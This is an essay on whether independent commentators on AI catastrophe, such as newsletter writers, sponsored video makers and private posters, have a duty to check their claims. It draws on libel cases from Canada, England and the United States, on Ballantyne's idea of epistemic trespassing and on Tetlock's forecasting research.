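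The sceptic's first premise explains why readers can complain about the reporter, and about the columnist, whose freedom to give opinions doesn't extend to inventing survey results. But suppose the newsletter writer was a reporter until Friday, lost her job, and on Monday started a newsletter on the same subject for many of the same readers. If her duty came only from her post, she could publish the sentence on Monday without fault. That would be odd, because her readers rely on her as much as they did on Friday. The sceptic might reply that they still trust her because of her old job. Yet readers can trust a newsletter writer who never worked for a newspaper just as much, so the old job can't be the whole explanation.

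Whether the second premise holds depends on what counts as a role. The newsletter writer has no employer, but her subscribers pay her every month to follow AI research for them, which gives her a role of a kind. On Goldberg's account, a practice entitles people to expect something only if it has widely acknowledged standards, and the sceptic can fairly answer that newsletters lack such standards. The video maker has a contract, but it entitles the sponsor, not the viewers, to expect things of him. Sponsorship rules may require him to disclose the payment, but they don't require him to read the survey.

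The third premise seems right about the man with 150 followers, at least if he read the claim in a newspaper he had reason to trust. Few people would say he should have looked up the paper. The premise is less plausible for someone with a large audience, because how much care is sensible depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A man may take a chance on eating a doubtful mussel himself, but he shouldn't serve it to the guests if he has volunteered to cook for his cousin's wedding, even though he has no professional role in either case.

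So the argument fails if something other than a role can create a duty to check. There are at least four candidates.

### What anyone takes on by asserting something

Goldberg argues that some expectations about what people may say and believe apply to everyone, whatever their job, because everyone needs to share information. Someone who states flatly that a survey found something invites others to take their word for it and implies that they are in a position to know. If they aren't, their listeners have grounds for complaint, whether or not the speaker is a journalist.

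This duty requires a speaker to have enough evidence for the claim as worded. A speaker can meet it by finding better evidence or by making a weaker claim, such as "I read somewhere that a lot of AI researchers are worried." The duty applies to all five speakers. If the private poster took the claim from an anonymous comment, he should not have stated it as fact.

It doesn't cover people who avoid asserting anything, such as someone who shares a frightening video with only the comment "Thoughts?" It also rarely requires anyone to do research. The private poster who relied on a good newspaper had reasonable grounds, and the newsletter writer could offer the same excuse. We need something else to explain why we expect more of her.

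### Presenting oneself as informed

If a newsletter's slogan is "I read the AI research so you don't have to," its writer can't excuse herself by saying that she saw a claim in a newspaper, because she has told her readers that she reads the research itself.

On this ground, speakers who claim, or clearly imply, that they have knowledge or have done some work owe their audience that knowledge or work. They can imply it without saying so, since viewers of a science channel will naturally assume that the presenter has looked at the science. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that AI safety groups tend to approach science educators and people who already post about AI, including the hosts of Veritasium, a YouTube channel with more than 20 million subscribers. A sponsor who chooses such a presenter benefits from the audience's assumption, so the presenter can't fairly disown it.

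The private poster has made no such claim, and neither has a comedian with millions of followers who says whatever comes to mind about AI. Someone could even try to avoid the duty by building a reputation for knowing little about the subject.

### Known reliance by a large audience

Checking the survey would take the newsletter writer ten minutes. If each of her 200,000 readers had to check it instead, it would take them more than 33,000 hours in total, or about 17 years of full-time work. If she doesn't check and only a tenth of them believe her, 20,000 people will be wrong about what AI researchers think. A tenth of the private poster's followers would be 15 people, and he could correct himself the next time he saw them.

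But other people's reliance alone can't create a duty. Immanuel Kant's neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his afternoon walk, but that didn't oblige him to leave on time. The newsletter writer, unlike Kant, asks people to subscribe and publishes her claims for them to believe. So this ground applies only if a speaker invites people to rely on what she says and knows, or could easily know, that many do. It applies to the comedian if he seriously urges his followers to believe his claims about AI.

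A standard based only on audience size can miss influential writers with few readers. A newsletter with 300 subscribers may do more harm than one with 200,000 if the 300 draft legislation. The duty to check claims has no minimum audience, but people can expect more checking when the audience is larger or when more is at stake in what its members are likely to do with the information.

A private post may spread to a million people overnight. The person who wrote it couldn't have known that they would rely on him, so their reliance doesn't show that he should have checked the claim before posting. But once he sees how far the post has spread, he does know, and it would take him little time to look into a challenge and post a correction.

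### The customs of a writing community

Some writers on AI post on the forum LessWrong and related blogs, where many posts begin with an "epistemic status", a line in which the writer states how confident they are and sometimes how much work they put into the post. Some writers also attach probabilities to their predictions and later publish the results, as the blogger Scott Alexander did for years.

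Many of them use the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the probability the writer gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A writer who gave 95 percent to something that never happened scores 0.90, while one who gave 70 percent scores 0.49. Writers get the best expected score by giving the probability they actually believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70 percent likely can expect a score of 0.21 for saying so, but 0.27 for exaggerating to 95 percent.

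No one could use the score of an extinction forecast, so the useful scores are those on nearer questions.

This ground applies only when readers know about a custom and the writer has joined in it. A writer who labels a post "confident, read the survey" without having read it betrays the trust of readers who understand the label. The custom can't bind a newspaper columnist who has never heard of it, and a new reader who arrives through a link may not know what the label means. A writer who usually scores her predictions may have only a habit, like Benton's professor with her quick reviews, and skipping a year would then break no rule. But if she skipped only the years in which she did badly, she would mislead readers about her record.

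A custom of stating confidence doesn't guarantee that writers do much checking. A writer can follow it perfectly by publishing a false claim labeled "low confidence, haven't looked this up," though readers would at least know how little to trust it.

| Ground | What creates the duty | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Asserting something | Stating it as fact | People who only hint, ask or share; it asks little of anyone with decent second-hand grounds |
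| Presenting oneself as informed | Claiming or implying knowledge or research | Private posters, and entertainers who claim no knowledge |
| Known reliance | Inviting many people to rely on one, and knowing that they do | Writers with few readers, and posters who don't expect their words to spread |
| Community customs | Joining in a practice that readers recognise | Everyone outside the community |

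The newsletter writer should have opened the survey, because she asserted the claim, said she reads the research, and knew that 200,000 people were relying on her. The video maker should have opened it too, if he presents himself as a guide to the science. The private poster needed only decent grounds for the claim. The sceptic is therefore right about the private poster but wrong about the other two.

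### How libel law answered a similar question

Courts have had to decide whether people who publish without a newsroom deserve the protection that careful journalists get, and how much care they must take in return.

Canada's leading case arose from a Toronto Star article about local opposition to a private golf course that the businessman Peter Grant planned for his lakefront estate. According to the judgment, reposted in *a good day for canadian journalism p2* (2009), the article quoted a neighbour as saying that "everyone thinks it's a done deal" because of Grant's influence. The reporter had tried to verify the allegations and had asked Grant for comment, but he chose not to give any. A jury still awarded Grant and his company $1.475 million, because under the law at the time even a careful newspaper could lose if it couldn't prove its story true in court.

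In 2009 the Supreme Court of Canada created a defence to defamation for people who publish on matters of public interest, if they can show they were diligent in trying to verify the allegation, given the circumstances. Extracts in the Canadian Media Lawyers Association's *Grant v. Torstar* show that the judges called the defence "responsible communication" instead of "responsible journalism" because many of the people who now publish news online aren't journalists. The judges thought journalists' standards were a useful guide for everyone but expected standards to change with the new media. A more serious allegation requires more checking, and wanting to publish first is no more an excuse for a blogger than for a reporter. People also may not repeat a defamatory statement just because someone else has already published it.

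In England, section 4 of the *Defamation Act 2013* protects a defendant who published a statement on a matter of public interest and "reasonably believed" that publishing it was in the public interest. The court must consider all the circumstances, and two cases show how much the speaker's role matters.

David de Freitas's daughter killed herself shortly before her trial on a charge of making a false accusation of rape. He told the press that prosecutors might have been wrong to charge her. The man she had accused sued him for libel, but did not sue the news organisations. In *Economou v de Freitas*, the trial judge, Warby (2016), accepted that de Freitas had believed he was acting in the public interest. Whether that belief was reasonable depended on the checks one could expect "of the particular defendant", as quoted in Farrer & Co's *Is it interesting?*. De Freitas hadn't asked the accused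 man for comment or tried to verify the allegations, but his role was closer to a source's than a journalist's, so he could leave those tasks to the newspapers.

The Court of Appeal agreed in 2018. The claimant objected that this created "contributor immunity", which would let someone run a media campaign on bad information and leave the checking to others (Garner, 2018, *Economou v de Freitas, Court of Appeal guidance on "public interest" defence*). The court replied that everything would depend on the facts. An AI campaigner who gives interviews every week would have a weaker claim to such leniency than a bereaved father who had little choice about how to make his point.

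Patrick Smith, who ran a blog about the Bedfordshire village of Caddington, fared much worse. According to Wiggin's *High Court finds “citizen journalist” liable for defamation*, Smith wrote that the property developer Stephen Doyle had confirmed reading false documents before a rugby club sent them to its members. Doyle had told him the opposite by telephone. A second article wrongly said that the police had arrested Doyle for blackmail. Warby, again the judge, considered that the blog was a community website but refused to make allowances for Smith's lack of training. Smith had to pay £37,500 in all, including £7,500 for the blackmail article, which had about 70 views.

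In *A closer look at the public interest defence*, Lovell (2019) concludes from the two cases that English courts will expect less of someone who contributes to another person's story than of someone who writes and publishes their own. This difference is reasonable, because newsrooms could check what De Freitas said, while only Smith was going to check Smith's blog. The lack of an institution can therefore be a reason to expect more of an independent writer, as well as the reason the sceptic gives for expecting less.

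More recent English cases don't relax the standard. *“Free software” activist wins libel claim over alleged responsibility for harassment campaign* (Simkins, 2026) describes a couple who ran two websites about free software and had to pay £70,000 to an engineer they had accused of orchestrating abuse against them. They offered no evidence that they had believed publication was in the public interest. The judge added that they would have struggled anyway, because nothing suggested they had checked their claims and they had never asked the engineer for his side. Another defendant, whose YouTube channel had more than 79,000 subscribers, also lost a libel claim. But the court had struck out his defence because he broke procedural rules (Squires, 2026, *Franklin William Rzucek v Alan Vinnicombe*), so his case doesn't show how much checking a YouTuber has to do.

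American libel law came to treat bloggers and journalists equally by a different route. The blogger Crystal Cox had accused a finance company and a bankruptcy trustee of fraud and money-laundering. According to the Digital Media Law Project's *A Quick Thought on Bloggers, Opinion, and Today's Ruling* (2014), the trial judge denied her a constitutional protection that requires anyone suing for libel to show at least negligence. A federal appeals court disagreed in *Obsidian Finance Group v. Cox*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bloggers = Media for First Amendment Libel Law Purposes* (2014), written by Cox's lawyer, quotes the court's view that the protection doesn't depend on whether the speaker is a trained journalist or tried to get both sides of the story. According to Justia's *Obsidian Finance Group v. Cox* (2014), the court ordered a new trial over one of Cox's posts and treated the others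 as protected opinion.

| Law | Who has to prove what | Whether the speaker's role matters |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, *Grant v Torstar* | The speaker must prove diligence in trying to verify the claim | The defence is open to anyone, with journalists' standards as a guide |
| England, section 4 | The speaker must prove a reasonable belief that publishing was in the public interest | Yes, since contributors need to do less than people who publish their own work |
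| United States, *Obsidian v Cox* | The person suing must prove that the speaker was at least negligent about the truth | No |

A blogger can't escape a libel claim in any of the three countries simply by saying that he isn't a journalist. Judges have applied duties of care to people running websites from home, and have adjusted those duties to what each person was doing. This undermines the idea that such duties make sense only inside an institution. It doesn't settle what independent writers owe their audiences morally, because the courts were deciding who should pay for a damaged reputation.

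### Why libel law rarely reaches catastrophe claims

Libel law protects the reputations of particular people and organisations, and most catastrophe claims don't mention any. The false sentence about the survey contains no accusation, and neither does "AI will kill everyone by 2030" or "AI can never escape human control." Millions of people could believe any of these claims and make bad decisions as a result, but they couldn't sue for libel.

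The law becomes relevant when a catastrophe claim includes an accusation. A commentator could be sued for writing that a named engineer hid a failed safety test, or that a named researcher's warning was a deliberate fraud. Such an accusation, if wrong, carries more legal risk than a mistaken prediction about humanity's future.

Legislators could try to close this gap by penalising careless claims about AI, but it seems better to leave those claims to critics. Under such a law, courts would have to decide which forecasts of the end of humanity were reasonable, and governments that wanted to promote or restrain the AI industry would write the rules. Critics can still borrow the Canadian court's principle that more serious allegations need more checking, if they judge seriousness by the harm to a misled audience instead of to a reputation.

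### Experts outside their field

Some commentators have no role in journalism but do have a professorship or a famous prize, which may lead audiences to trust them on subjects they have never studied. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgment in a field where they lack the evidence or the skill to interpret it. *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty*, a post on LessWrong, quotes his example of Linus Pauling, a Nobel prizewinner in chemistry who promoted large doses of vitamin C. When medical researchers tested the treatment and reported that it didn't have the promised effects, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

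Experts who trespass on another field present themselves as informed even if they don't say so, because audiences take their titles as a sign that they are. A physicist who repeats the false sentence about the survey will probably convince more people than the private poster would, although her training doesn't cover what AI researchers think. She owes her audience either the ten minutes of checking or a plain statement that she hasn't checked.

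It is harder to say when an outsider may reject a whole field. Ballantyne describes how someone might justify dismissing astrology on the grounds that astrologers, despite having evidence and skills that he lacks, have no reliable method. *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty* objects that this will convince only people who already think the field is worthless, and that the same reasoning could be used to dismiss religion or critical theory. AI commentary contains many dismissals like this. Some sceptics treat AI safety research as a modern astrology, and some people who fear AI treat economists and political scientists as too ignorant of the technology to be worth hearing. A fair dismissal would point to something that outsiders can examine, such as a method that has failed when tested.

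In the Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The question is especially awkward for AI catastrophe, which involves machine learning, computer security, economics and the behaviour of governments. Nearly everyone who discusses the whole subject has to go beyond their own expertise, so if such trespassing were always wrong, almost no one could give an overall view.

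Levy and Varley offer a more workable standard in *Mind the guardrails*. They argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that to be justified they also need a good sense of whom to defer to and how. This means taking specialists' opinions and the state of their debates very seriously. By that standard, a novelist who knows which questions to take to a security researcher could write a better newsletter about AI catastrophe than a machine-learning professor who assumes that knowing how models learn has taught him how parliaments behave.

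### Pundits' records

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's research gives little support to the idea that people with institutional posts make better forecasts than people without them. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. As a group, they did worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. The experts the media consulted most were, if anything, more overconfident than the rest.

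Specialists were also hardly better at forecasting in their own fields than in others, which complicates Ballantyne's warning. A trespasser may be much more likely than a specialist to get a fact wrong, such as the wording of a survey question, but not much worse at predicting events ten years ahead. Audiences who reject the trespasser's forecast may therefore be wrong to put much faith in the specialist's.

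Tetlock also found that people who explained everything with one big idea made worse forecasts than people who drew on many. That is a reason to be wary of writers who see every new AI model as another step towards extinction, and of those who see every one as more hype. Many of the experts he studied excused their failed forecasts by saying that the event had nearly happened or was merely late, which was easier to do because nobody else was keeping a record.

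His forecasters were predicting elections, wars and economic growth, not AI, so we can't use his results to judge how good any particular AI commentator is. But they suggest that a post at a newspaper or a think tank is a poor substitute for a track record. An independent writer who publishes dated predictions and scores them, including the ones she got wrong, gives readers better evidence of her judgment than a celebrated columnist who never does.

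### Free speech and outsiders who turn out right

Everyone has a right to speak about the end of the world, but a right to say something doesn't make it a good thing to say. Cox won her appeal without showing that her accusations were true or that she had been careful. One objection is that a duty to check would turn this right into a privilege for professionals. But the newsletter writer's critics are also using their freedom of speech when they point out that she never opened the survey.

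The objection applies more strongly to how people enforce such duties. The Canadian judges worried about "libel chill", in which fear of a lawsuit stops people from publishing reliable and important material. Fear of an angry online crowd can have a similar effect, particularly on people with no employer to defend them. After a first mistake, critics can usually ask for a correction before they question the person's character.

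A related worry is that a duty to check would silence outsiders who turn out to be right. Outsiders usually have less time and money than a newspaper, and AI companies may not answer their emails. Some outsiders also recognize a danger or a false alarm before the experts do. If they had to wait for specialists to agree, the public might hear from them too late.

The four grounds don't require anyone to agree with specialists, or even to be right. An outsider who believes that nearly all AI researchers underestimate or exaggerate the danger can say so, as long as she describes their views accurately and gives her reasons for rejecting them. The false sentence about the survey would weaken the case of an outsider who thinks they underestimate it, because it attributes her own opinion to the researchers and hides the disagreement she needs to explain.

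What people can expect of an outsider should also depend on what she can do. She can't make Anthropic answer her questions, but she can ask them and tell her readers if she gets no reply. She can also take what she knows to a news organisation, as de Freitas did, so that its reporters can check what she can't. The duty will still make some outsiders hesitate over a claim they can't fully support, and now and then the claim will be true. They can reduce this problem by publishing the claim as a suspicion, with their reasons, instead of keeping quiet.

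### "I am no expert"

Many independent writers try to escape responsibility with a disclaimer. A good disclaimer does change what readers can fairly expect. If a novelist writes that she is no expert on AI, her readers can't complain when she misses a subtle flaw in a safety test.

Adding "I'm no expert" to the claim that "a survey found that most AI researchers expect AI to wipe out humanity" doesn't make the claim more acceptable, because reading a survey's results takes no expertise. The disclaimer excuses poor judgment of technical evidence, but not a failure to check the source. "I haven't read the survey" would be the honest disclaimer, though most writers who had to add it would probably go and read the survey.

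English judges are also sceptical of writers who use being an amateur as an excuse. According to Wiggin, the judge in Smith's case said that one shouldn't assume readers would discount a serious accusation because the writer was an amateur who tended to overstate things. Readers who do remember a disclaimer may even admire the writer's modesty and believe the next sentence more.

A disclaimer works best when it addresses the claim itself and appears right beside it. When *SciShow* presenter Hank Green said of the danger "me, personally, I dunno", he made clear how confident he was, which "I am no expert" would not have done.

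A writer who sells her work as expert analysis cannot easily disclaim that expertise. If a newsletter writer charges for "the analysis you can trust" but adds at the bottom of each issue that nothing in it should be relied on, her subscribers can reasonably hold her to the promise that persuaded them to pay.
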